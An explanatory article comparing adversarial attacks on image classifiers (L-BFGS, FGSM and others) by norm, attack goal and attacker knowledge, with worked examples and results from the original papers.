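# Comparing adversarial attacks on neural networks by norm, target and attacker knowledge

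## What the attacks do and the terms in which they are compared

An adversarial attack on an image classifier slightly changes an image that the classifier labels correctly, so that the classifier gives it a wrong label. The changed image is called an adversarial example, and the array of numbers added to the pixels is called the perturbation, written δ. Often a person comparing the two images sees no difference. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". It shows photographs that AlexNet, a well-known network, recognised correctly, next to slightly altered copies that AlexNet labelled as ostriches in every case.

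The idea of fooling a trained classifier predates deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces early cases to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. It classifies them all as "evasion attacks", in which the attacker changes only the inputs to the trained model and does not interfere with its training.

Five attacks established the terms in which attacks on deep networks are compared: L-BFGS (2013), the fast gradient sign method or FGSM (2014), DeepFool (2015), the Jacobian-based saliency map attack or JSMA (2015), and the Carlini and Wagner attacks (2016). All five start from a trained network and an image. They differ in what counts as a small change to the image and in which wrong labels count as success, so comparing success rates or distances across papers means little unless the reader knows which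 definitions each paper used.

### What an image classifier computes

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image with h rows and w columns has h × w intensities, and a colour image has three times as many, because each pixel has one each for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each intensity in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most attack papers divide these values by 255, so they lie between 0 and 1 and the smallest change an 8-bit file can record is 1/255, about 0.004.

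The network passes this list through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants called biases, and applies some simple non-linear function. What comes out at the end is one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write as Z(x), and the predicted label is the class with the largest one. A last step, softmax, turns logits into numbers that behave like probabilities:

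F(x)_i = exp(Z(x)_i) / Σ_j exp(Z(x)_j)

The softmax outputs are all positive and sum to 1. Softmax preserves the ranking of the classes, so the logits and the probabilities give the same label. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits. The difference between two logits is a logit margin, and its sign shows which of the two classes ranks higher.

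A classifier small enough to solve by hand makes this concrete. It has four pixels, x1 to x4, and three classes, A, B and C:

Z_A = −1.5(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4) + 3

Z_B = 2.5x1 − 1.5(x2 + x3 + x4) − 0.2

Z_C = 0.5(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4) − 2.6

The image is a uniform grey, x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Its logits are 0, −1.2 and −1.6, so the label is A. Softmax gives A a probability of about 0.665, B about 0.200 and C about 0.134. To change the label, an attacker has to push one of two margins above zero:

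Z_B − Z_A = 4x1 − 3.2

Z_C − Z_A = 2(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4) − 5.6

At x, B's margin over A is −1.2 and C's is −1.6. B's margin depends on a single pixel, while C's depends on all four equally. This classifier has no hidden layers and, unlike real networks, is linear everywhere, so the reader can check the result of every attack on it by hand.

### The three datasets

The networks in the original papers learned from much larger images, mostly from three public collections. MNIST consists of handwritten digits. *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) explains that the writers were Census Bureau employees and high-school students, and that the students' digits were harder to read. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny colour photographs of animals and vehicles, which *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton) describes as divided into ten classes that do not overlap.

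ImageNet is much larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest based on it, which began in 2010. In attack papers, "ImageNet" usually refers to the 2012 contest data, which has 1,000 classes and more than a million training images, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*. The catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists no fixed height or width for the images, so whoever trains a network has to resize them first. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) describes them as 256 × 256, and the table uses that size.

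| Dataset | Image size | Values per image | Classes | Training images | Held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet (2012) | varies; here 256 × 256, colour | 196,608 | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 (validation) |

The collections also differ in how much change an image can tolerate. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that nearly every pixel in an MNIST image is clearly either ink or background. A person can therefore still read a digit after every pixel has shifted by a quarter of the full range, but a photograph changed that much would look badly damaged, so perturbation sizes that are normal on MNIST are far too large for the other two collections.

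### Gradients that point at the image

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class y:

J(x, y) = −log F(x)_y

The loss is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. On the four-pixel image, with A as the correct class, the loss is −log 0.665, or about 0.41. If A's probability fell to 0.1, the loss would be about 2.3.

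During training, an algorithm computes the derivative of this loss with respect to every weight and bias, averaged over a batch of images, and nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, leaving the images unchanged. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes the derivative with respect to each value of one image. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), which introduced JSMA, describes the earlier attacks as taking the gradients meant for updating the network and using them to update the input.

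The result is the input gradient. For an MNIST digit, it is a list of 784 numbers, one for each pixel, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value rises. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients during training, can compute it with little computation. The algorithm applies the chain rule backwards from the loss through the layers, and only has to continue past the first layer to reach the pixels.

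An attacker can differentiate a logit or a margin just as well as the loss. On the four-pixel classifier the input gradient of Z_B − Z_A is (4, 0, 0, 0) and that of Z_C − Z_A is (2, 2, 2, 2). The loss gradient is a mixture of such margin gradients, with the probabilities of the wrong classes as weights:

∇J = Σ F(x)_i ∇(Z_i − Z_y), summed over every class i other than y

A rival class with a substantial probability affects the loss gradient more than one to which the network assigns almost no probability. The margin gradients are the same at every image in a linear model, but in a deep network they change from point to point and describe the margins only close to the image. Most of the stronger attacks therefore take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

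### Three ways to measure the change

"Slightly" needs a number. Papers nearly always get it from one of the Lp norms, which for a perturbation with n values have the general form

‖δ‖_p = (|δ_1|^p + … + |δ_n|^p)^(1/p)

Three members of the family matter here:

- L0, the number of values that changed at all: ‖δ‖_0 = #{i : δ_i ≠ 0}
- L2, the ordinary Euclidean length: ‖δ‖_2 = √(δ_1² + … + δ_n²)
- L∞, the largest change to any single value: ‖δ‖_∞ = max |δ_i|

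L∞ is the limit of the general formula as p grows. L0 is only loosely called a norm, since the formula is undefined at p = 0. The vector δ = (0.1, −0.2, 0.2, 0) has an L0 norm of 3, an L2 norm of √0.09 = 0.3, and an L∞ norm of 0.2.

Papers also differ in how they calculate the same norm. In colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once however many of its three channels have changed; counting channels separately can give an L0 figure up to three times as large for the same image. L2 is reported in at least three ways. Carlini and Wagner report the plain length, which is 0.3 in the example above. Szegedy and colleagues divide the sum of squares by n before taking the root, which would give 0.15. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, divide by n and take no root, which would give 0.0225.

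Image size also affects the L2 norm. A perturbation that moves every value by ε has an L∞ norm of ε on any dataset, but its L2 norm is ε√n, where n is the number of values in the image. This is 28ε on MNIST, about 55ε on CIFAR-10 and about 443ε on ImageNet at the size in the table.

The norms are meant to approximate how visible a perturbation is, but the justifications for them are less rigorous than their formulas. Goodfellow and colleagues justify L∞ without appealing to human vision. They argue that if every pixel changes by less than the storage format can record, the camera or file would have discarded the change, so a classifier should not react to it. This argument works well for changes below 1/255, but many published attacks use larger ones. Carlini and Wagner do not choose a best norm and say that none perfectly measures what people see. Which of two perturbations is smaller can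 also depend on the norm.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) go further and call the whole Lp setting "highly limited". For instance, an attacker hiding malware needs the program to still do its damage, but the number of bytes changed hardly matters. They still use Lp norms because a precise limit makes a claim testable, and because a model that fails against tiny Lp changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker.

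### Which wrong label counts

C(x) denotes the label the classifier gives to x. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines the two usual goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if C(x + δ) ≠ y, where y is the correct label. A targeted attack succeeds only if C(x + δ) = t, where t is a class the attacker chose beforehand. On the four-pixel image, an untargeted attack succeeds if the label becomes B or C, but an attack targeting C fails if the label becomes B. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each image has 999 possible targets, some much harder to reach than others.

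Switching from an untargeted to a targeted attack usually takes only a small change to the objective, from lowering the network's confidence in the true class to raising its confidence in the target class (*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, 2022).

Papers also differ on what counts as a wrong prediction. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on models whose internals the attacker cannot see, judge success against the image's true label. Others use the model's prediction before the attack. The two definitions agree if the experiment starts only from images the model classifies correctly, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues note that not every paper does this. Including misclassified images can greatly reduce the average change an attack needs. Carlini and Wagner remark that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attack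 that can choose the easiest wrong class needs no change on the other 20% of images.

### Smallest change or fixed budget

An attacker wants to cause a confident mistake with a tiny perturbation, but there is a trade-off between the two goals. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than a hundred attack implementations, treats this as an optimisation problem with two objectives. Most attacks fall into two families, according to which objective they constrain and which they optimise.

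A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works:

minimise ‖δ‖_p subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^n

A fixed-budget attack accepts any perturbation up to a set size ε and makes the error as bad as it can:

maximise J(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^n

The minimum-norm and fixed-budget formulations here are for untargeted attacks. A targeted minimum-norm attack instead requires C(x + δ) = t, and a targeted fixed-budget attack minimises J(x + δ, t). The box constraint on x + δ keeps every pixel intensity within the valid range.

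*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) places L-BFGS and the Carlini and Wagner attacks in the minimum-norm family and FGSM in the other family. DeepFool is also a minimum-norm attack, since it moves the input toward the nearest decision boundary. JSMA fits neither family neatly, since it changes pixels until the network outputs the target label or the changes reach a preset limit.

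For a fixed-budget attack, papers report the success rate at ε or its complement, robust accuracy, which is the share of test images the model still classifies correctly under attack. For a minimum-norm attack, they report the mean or median distance. Suppose the smallest successful perturbations found for five correctly classified images have L∞ sizes of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.09. The median distance is 0.04. At a budget of 0.03, the attack succeeds on two of the five images, so robust accuracy is 60%. At a budget of 0.05, it succeeds on four, so robust accuracy is 20%.

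The list of distances therefore gives the success rate at every budget, whereas a single run at ε = 0.03 doesn't show what the rate would be at 0.05. Cinà and colleagues complain that attacks from the two families can't be compared directly when one is reported as a success rate at a single budget and the other as a median distance, and much of the early literature reports only these figures.

Whichever score a paper uses, the result depends on the attack as well as the model. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists at a given distance, though there may be a closer one. If an attack fails, an adversarial example may still exist. Carlini and Wagner write that attacks give an upper bound on a network's robustness, that a lower bound requires a mathematical proof, and that a weak attack gives an upper bound too loose to be useful.

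### What the attacker can read from the model

The remaining difference between attackers is what they know. Sorting them by what they can get out of the model gives four levels, and the four-pixel classifier illustrates each of them:

- With white-box access the attacker has the architecture and all the parameters, here twelve weights and three biases, and can compute any gradient exactly.
- With score-based access the attacker can submit images and read back logits or probabilities, such as 0.665, 0.200 and 0.134, but has to estimate gradients by changing the input and watching the scores move.
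- With decision-based access the only reply is the label, "A", which stays the same until the image crosses a boundary.
- With no access at all the attacker builds adversarial examples on some other model and hopes they carry over, which is a transfer attack.

Attackers with more access can also use transfer attacks, and many attackers combine them with queries. The five founding attacks all need gradients, so in their original form they are white-box attacks. Brendel and colleagues classify FGSM, DeepFool, JSMA and Carlini and Wagner's attack this way, and NIST does the same for the 2013 method.

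Sources define the "box" terms for attacker knowledge differently. Carlini and Wagner call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters. NIST's definition also requires the training data, and it classes an attacker who has the parameters but not the data as "gray-box". The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses "grey-box" for an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, which is a much weaker position. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists a fourth term, "no-box", for an attacker with no knowledge and no direct access.

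Of these terms, "black-box" varies the most in meaning. Suya and colleagues collected 164 black-box attacks and sorted them by whether the attacker can send queries before the final attempt, whether the model returns one label, the top few scores or all of them, and how much data, of what quality, the attacker starts with. Attacks that two papers both call "black-box" can differ on all of these criteria.

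Carlini, Athalye and colleagues defend the practice of giving the attacker full knowledge of the model by citing Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography under which a designer assumes that the enemy knows how the system works. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but a model that withstands a less informed attacker may still fail against a fully informed one.

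### Papernot's grid

In 2015, Papernot and colleagues published an early classification of these possibilities for deep networks along two axes, the attacker's goal and the attacker's capability. It covers attacks on a trained network but not tampering with its training.

Papernot's grid lists four goals in rising order of difficulty. Confidence reduction only makes the network less sure, as when A's probability on the four-pixel image drops from 0.665 to 0.5 and the label stays A. Misclassification means any wrong label. Targeted misclassification produces an input that the network assigns to a chosen class. The input need not look like anything; the paper's example is a noise-filled image that a network classified as a television. Source/target misclassification starts from a particular image of one class and alters it so that the network assigns it to a chosen other class. Later papers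 mostly use "targeted" for this last goal, which is narrower than Papernot's use of the word because the attacker can't start from just any input.

The capability axis has five levels, which the paper calls "loosely organized" from strongest to weakest.

| Level in the grid | What the attacker has | Closest later term |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and network architecture | The data, the training algorithm and loss, the layers and all weights | White-box, in NIST's full sense |
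| Network architecture | The layers, activation functions, weights and biases | White-box, in Carlini and Wagner's sense |
| Training data | A substitute dataset from the same distribution, but no knowledge of the network | Transfer attack |
| Oracle | The network's outputs for inputs of the attacker's choosing | Score-based or decision-based |
| Samples | Pairs of inputs and outputs that the attacker could not choose | No interactive access |

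"Network architecture" is the level whose name is most likely to mislead, because it includes knowledge of the trained weights. The oracle level resembles a chosen-plaintext attack in cryptography, and the samples level resembles a known-plaintext attack. Papernot and colleagues expected the samples level to be useful only with very large numbers of input-output pairs. The levels are only loosely ordered by strength, since an attacker with a substitute dataset and one with an oracle have different information, and neither is clearly stronger. The oracle level also groups attackers who see probabilities with those who see only a label, two cases that later work needed to distinguish.

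JSMA assumes knowledge at the network-architecture level and aims for source/target misclassification, which puts it in the same cell as L-BFGS and the Carlini and Wagner attacks. The original FGSM and DeepFool need the same knowledge but aim only for misclassification, so the five attacks fill just two of the grid's twenty cells. The grid has no axis for the norm, which is what distinguishes JSMA, which keeps the number of changed pixels small, from L-BFGS, which keeps the Euclidean distance small.

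## L-BFGS, the search for the closest image with a chosen label

The oldest of the five attacks looks for the closest image that a network assigns to a class of the attacker's choosing. Szegedy and colleagues posed this as a targeted minimum-norm problem in the L2 norm:

minimise ‖δ‖_2 subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^n

In the original paper, r is the perturbation and l is the target label. The attack is named after L-BFGS, the optimisation algorithm used there to solve the problem approximately.

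The four-pixel classifier is linear, so no algorithm is needed to find the closest image. The boundary between two classes is flat, so the shortest path to it runs along the gradient of the logit margin, and the distance is the size of the margin divided by the length of that gradient. B's margin over A is −1.2 and its gradient (4, 0, 0, 0) has length 4, so the closest B image is 0.30 away, at δ = (0.3, 0, 0, 0). C's margin is −1.6 and its gradient (2, 2, 2, 2) also has length 4, so the closest C image is 0.40 away, at δ = (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). Both images lie on a boundary, where two logits tie, so the attacker has to go slightly further to change the label.

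### Replacing the label with a loss

A deep network has no such formula, and its label is hard to use in a search. The label stays constant as the pixels change and then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which way to change the pixels. Carlini and Wagner say existing algorithms struggle with the label constraint because it is "highly non-linear".

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, add that the untargeted version of the problem is non-convex even for a linear model. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it, and optimisation is much easier over convex sets. The four-pixel classifier mislabels (1, 0, 0, 0) as B and (0, 1, 1, 1) as C, but the point halfway between them is the original grey image, which it labels A. Naming a target removes this obstacle for a linear classifier,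 because the images it labels B form a convex set, but the images that a deep network labels B generally don't.

Szegedy and colleagues therefore dropped the label constraint and added a penalty in its place:

minimise c‖δ‖ + J(x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^n

Here J(x + δ, t) is the loss the network would have if t were the correct class. Cross-entropy falls smoothly as the probability of t rises, so its gradient can guide the search long before the label changes. The positive constant c sets how heavily distance is weighted against the loss. Carlini and Wagner restate the formula with the squared L2 norm, as do Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) in *Foolbox*, a software library of attacks. The squared norm is easier to optimise because it is smooth at δ = 0, where the unsquared norm has a kink.

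The loss includes the target t, so the attack is targeted and requires a chosen class. An attacker who would accept any error can run the attack once for each wrong class and keep the result closest to the original image. Tabacof and Valle judged that this would take too much computation on ImageNet and drew target labels at random. If the user names no target, Foolbox uses the class that a simpler gradient attack reaches.

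The optimiser also needs the gradient of J with respect to the pixels, which makes this a white-box attack. Foolbox includes a variant that estimates the gradient numerically from the model's outputs, but Rauber and colleagues recommend it only for small inputs. Each estimate takes at least one query per pixel value.

### Finding the right c

The solution for a given value of c may not have the label t, so the attack has to try several values. Szegedy and colleagues describe a line search for the minimum c > 0 that gives the target label. Taken literally, this is backwards, because c multiplies the distance. A tiny c barely penalises distance, so the optimiser will move far from the original image to make the target label more probable. The closest adversarial example comes from the largest c that still succeeds.

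The four-pixel image shows the effect. These are the solutions for target B, using the squared norm:

| c | Change to pixel 1 | Change to pixels 2, 3 and 4 | Length of δ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.226 | −0.027 | 0.23 | A (attack fails) |
| 3.3 | 0.302 | −0.039 | 0.31 | B |
| 2 | 0.407 | −0.057 | 0.42 | B |
| 1 | 0.500 | −0.090 | 0.52 | B |

The attack switches from failure to success at c = 10/3. Lowering c further only lengthens the perturbation, and by c = 1 the first pixel has reached its maximum of 1.

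Some of the confusion in the literature arises because papers put the constant in different places. Tabacof and Valle multiply the loss by it instead of the distance, and in that case the lowest value that works is the best. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) multiplies the distance by c but describes trying "increasingly large values of c" until the attack succeeds, although each increase would make success less likely.

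Tabacof and Valle give a complete procedure for choosing the constant on the loss. It starts with a very small value and doubles it until the attack works. It then bisects, repeatedly trying the midpoint between the highest value known to fail and the lowest known to succeed and replacing one of the two, until the gap is negligible. Each optimisation starts from the perturbation the previous one found, which saves time.

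Even the best c doesn't give quite the shortest perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues write that the penalty method would be exact if the loss were convex, and is only approximate for neural networks. The cross-entropy loss of the four-pixel classifier is convex, yet at the switching point the perturbation for B is about (0.3, −0.038, −0.038, −0.038), with a length of 0.307 instead of 0.300. For C the length is about 0.419 instead of 0.400. The perturbations are longer because cross-entropy keeps falling as the target's probability rises, and the optimiser can raise B's probability partly by lowering C's, even though C wasn't preventing the label from changing to B. Convexity guarantees the shortest perturbation that reaches a given loss. With two classes that is also the shortest one that changes the label, but with three or more it need not be.

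### An optimiser that keeps pixels in range

L-BFGS stands for limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno, after the four mathematicians behind the original method. Gradient descent uses only the slope of a function. Newton's method also uses the curvature and usually needs far fewer steps, but for a function of n variables it requires an n × n table of second derivatives. That table would have about 615,000 entries for an MNIST digit and over 21 billion for an input to OverFeat, an ImageNet network whose inputs have 146,523 values.

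L-BFGS estimates the curvature from gradients it has already computed. After each step it stores two lists of n numbers, one with the change in position and one with the change in gradient, and keeps only the most recent pairs. Tabacof and Valle kept 15 pairs, which comes to 23,520 numbers for an MNIST digit. From these pairs the algorithm builds H, an approximate inverse of the curvature table, and moves in the direction −Hg, where g is the current gradient. The version in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) tries the full step first, and accepts a step length only if the function has dropped enough and its slope along that direction has flattened enough.

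The basic algorithm has no notion of a valid pixel and could propose an intensity of 1.3. The variant for problems with limits on each variable, L-BFGS-B, comes from Byrd, Lu and Nocedal, in *A Limited-Memory Algorithm for Bound-Constrained Optimization*. Each iteration goes roughly as follows:

1. Build a quadratic approximation of the function from the current gradient and the stored pairs.
2. Follow the direction of steepest descent, stopping each variable when it hits its limit, until the approximation stops falling.
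3. Hold the variables that have reached a limit fixed, and minimise the approximation over all the others.
4. Shorten the move if it would break a limit, then search along it for a point where the true function is low enough.

L-BFGS needs gradients but no second derivatives, and its storage grows only in proportion to the number of variables. It suits the attack because the variables are the pixels of one image. Tabacof and Valle contrast the 784 to 146,523 variables in their attacks with the hundreds of millions of weights that training has to adjust.

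### What the attack found

Szegedy and colleagues ran the attack on six small MNIST models, none of them convolutional. Three were linear classifiers that differed only in their weight decay λ, a training penalty that keeps weights small. Two were networks with two hidden layers, one with 100 units per layer and the other with 200. The sixth was a classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns features by reconstructing its inputs. The attack reduced every model's accuracy on the training images to 0%. The average distortion required, measured as the root mean square change per pixel, ranged from 0.058 for the smaller two-layer network to 0.14 for the linear model with the heaviest weight decay.

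That last model misclassified 20% of unaltered test images, though it might look like the most robust of the six. The two-layer networks and the autoencoder model misclassified less than 2% and needed distortions of 0.058 to 0.086. Random noise did little harm for its size. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the digits were hardly readable, but a model still classified 51% of them correctly.

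Szegedy and colleagues tested the larger networks less systematically. On AlexNet, the network behind the "ostrich" pictures, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508, less than two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. They say they chose the examples at random. They also attacked QuocNet, a network with about a billion parameters trained on about 10 million unlabelled YouTube frames. They trained a simple car detector on its final features and altered pictures of cars until the detector no longer recognised them. The detector had only two classes, so "not a car" was the only possible target. They give no distortion figure for this test.

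"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports that the attack found a visually close adversarial example for every sample on every network in the study. But the published evidence for the two large networks is mostly pictures.

### The same images on other networks

The researchers had expected the smallest successful perturbation to depend on random details of a particular training run. To check, they tested the altered images made for each of six MNIST models on the other five. The table shows the error rates on four of the models. The first row gives the errors on unaltered training images, and each of the other rows gives the errors on altered images from one source.

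| Source of the images | Distortion | Linear, λ = 10⁻⁴ | Linear, λ = 1 | Two-layer, 100 units | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0 | 6.7% | 21.2% | 0% | 0.57% |
| Linear, λ = 10⁻⁴ | 0.062 | 100% | 22.7% | 2% | 2.7% |
| Linear, λ = 10⁻² | 0.1 | 87.1% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 9.8% |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 0.14 | 71.9% | 100% | 48.1% | 34.4% |
| Two-layer, 100 units | 0.058 | 28.9% | 21.1% | 100% | 2% |
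| Two-layer, 200 units | 0.065 | 38.2% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 5.0% | 18.3% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.3 | 15.6% | 22.7% | 5% | 3.1% |

Error rates on other models range from 2% to 87.1%, and some of the middle values mean little. The linear model with λ = 1 already fails on 21.2% of unaltered images, so its 21.1% error rate on images made for the smaller two-layer network shows no effect. The sets of images that fool other models most often also have the largest distortions, which explains some of their success but not all of it. Images made for the λ = 1 model fool the smaller two-layer network 48.1% of the time, while noise with more than twice the distortion does so 5% of the time.

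All six models had been trained on the same images, so a second experiment split the 60,000 training digits into two halves. Two networks of different shapes were trained on the first half, and a third network on the second. Images made to fool one of the first two networks, at a distortion of 0.062, fooled the other 26.2% of the time and the third network 5.9% of the time, compared with a normal test error of about 2%. When the researchers scaled the same perturbations up to a distortion of 0.1, the rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size caused errors less than 3% of the time. This is expected of a minimum-norm attack, because it stops just past the boundary of the network it was computed on, and another network's boundary may lie a little further out.

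### Why such images exist

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples might be so improbable that they almost never appear in a test set, yet lie close to nearly every image, much as rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line. Tabacof and Valle tested whether adversarial examples are isolated points by adding random noise to 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers. They needed noise considerably stronger than the adversarial perturbation to escape the wrong label completely. The adversarial regions therefore have some volume, although the regions around the original images were even more stable. Goodfellow and colleagues objected to explanations based on the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, because linear classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples.

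The 2013 paper also calculated how much AlexNet could amplify a small change to its input. For each layer, the researchers bounded the ratio of the change in output to the change in input. The bounds run from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth, and the product of all eight is about 790,000. The researchers point out that this large product doesn't prove that nearby adversarial examples exist, because it is only an upper limit, though a small one would have ruled them out.

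### Cost and decline

The attack runs a whole optimisation for each value of c, and every iteration needs at least one forward and one backward pass through the network. With Tabacof and Valle's limit of 150 iterations, trying ten values of c can take 1,500 iterations for a single image. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) found that L-BFGS took from over 2 to over 50 seconds per image on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, while their own attack took at most 1.1 seconds. They gave no L-BFGS figures for ImageNet.

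The slowness of L-BFGS mattered most for defence. Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into the training of a small MNIST network and got its test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The error fell this far only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers, and they had to keep replacing old examples with new ones as the network changed. Goodfellow and colleagues say such training was impractical at the time because of the "expensive constrained optimization in the inner loop".

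DeepFool soon found slightly smaller perturbations than the slow L-BFGS search. When Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives for this kind of attack, cross-entropy, which L-BFGS had used, did worst. They still built their own attacks on Szegedy and colleagues' minimum-distance formulation, but with a different loss and optimiser. In 2024, ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, made Szegedy and colleagues' paper runner-up for its Test of Time Award.

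## The fast gradient sign method and its iterated versions

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an image using one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas L-BFGS may need more than a thousand passes. FGSM is a fixed-budget attack in the L∞ norm. The attacker sets ε, the most that any pixel value may change, and accepts the result of a single step. Carlini and Wagner stress that FGSM is designed to be fast rather than to find the closest adversarial example.

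### From a linear score to one step

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the attack from the simplest possible model, one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights are w, a perturbation δ changes the score by

w·δ = w_1δ_1 + … + w_nδ_n

Each term w_iδ_i is largest when δ_i has the same sign as w_i and has size ε, the maximum allowed. The best perturbation is therefore δ = ε·sign(w), where sign replaces each weight with +1, −1 or 0. This raises the score by ε(|w_1| + … + |w_n|), which equals εmn if m is the average size of a weight.

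The rise in the score grows with the number of inputs, n, even though the limit ε on the change to each input stays the same. Suppose the weights average 0.01 in absolute value and every input moves by 1/255. The score rises by only 0.03 on an MNIST digit, but by 7.7 on an ImageNet picture with 196,608 values. Random noise of the same size changes the score much less because its contributions mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, random signs on 784 pixels typically shift the score by about 1/28 as much as the best signs.

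A network's loss isn't linear in the pixels, but close to the image x it is approximately so:

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + ∇J(x, y)·δ

The input gradient now takes the place of w, which gives the attack:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇J(x, y))

Implementations usually also clip the result to the valid pixel range. The targeted version uses the loss for the target class t and reverses the sign, because the attacker now wants that loss to fall:

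x′ = x − ε·sign(∇J(x, t))

Taking the sign discards the size of each derivative, so a pixel that barely affects the loss changes by the same amount as the most influential one. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) omits the sign from the formula, which would make each pixel's change proportional to its derivative and would not keep that change within ε.

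### The step on four pixels

For the grey four-pixel image, the loss gradient is about (1.07, 0.27, 0.27, 0.27). All four entries are positive, so the untargeted step raises every pixel by ε. B's margin over A becomes 4ε − 1.2 and C's becomes 8ε − 1.6. C ties with A at ε = 0.2, and any larger step changes the label to C.

Class B was the runner-up on the original image, and the gradient is much larger at pixel 1, the only pixel that affects B's margin over class A, than at the others. The attack still changes the prediction to class C, because C gains from changes to all four pixels and a separate limit on each pixel lets the attacker change all of them by the maximum amount.

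An attacker aiming for B uses the gradient of −log F(x)_B, which is about (−2.93, 0.27, 0.27, 0.27). Reversing the signs raises pixel 1 and lowers the other three. B's score reaches A's at ε = 0.3. Lowering the three pixels doesn't help close that gap. They move only because, as with L-BFGS, lowering C's score also raises B's probability. Moving them increases the perturbation's L2 norm to 0.6, twice the distance to the closest B image.

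### Results on real networks

The first results came from networks that classified ordinary test images well. In the table, confidence is the average probability the model assigned to its wrong answers. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. A radial basis function (RBF) network scores an image by its distance from stored centres, and its response weakens as that distance grows.

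| Data | Model | ε | Error under FGSM | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Shallow softmax | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MNIST | Shallow RBF | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The values of ε for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are on different scales. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues preprocessed the CIFAR-10 images to have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 for CIFAR-10 isn't a tenth of the pixel range.

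The best-known example of the fast gradient sign method is a photograph of a panda, which the ImageNet network GoogLeNet labelled a gibbon after a step of ε = 0.007. That step equals the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts pixels to real numbers. It is larger than the usual 1/255 because GoogLeNet's conversion uses a different scale.

### Is linearity the cause?

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude step as evidence that networks have adversarial examples because they are too linear. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train, and many small input changes can then add up to a large change in the output. In one test, the researchers moved an MNIST digit along the FGSM direction and plotted the ten logits of a maxout network. The curves consisted of long straight pieces, and the wrong labels persisted over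 a wide range of ε.

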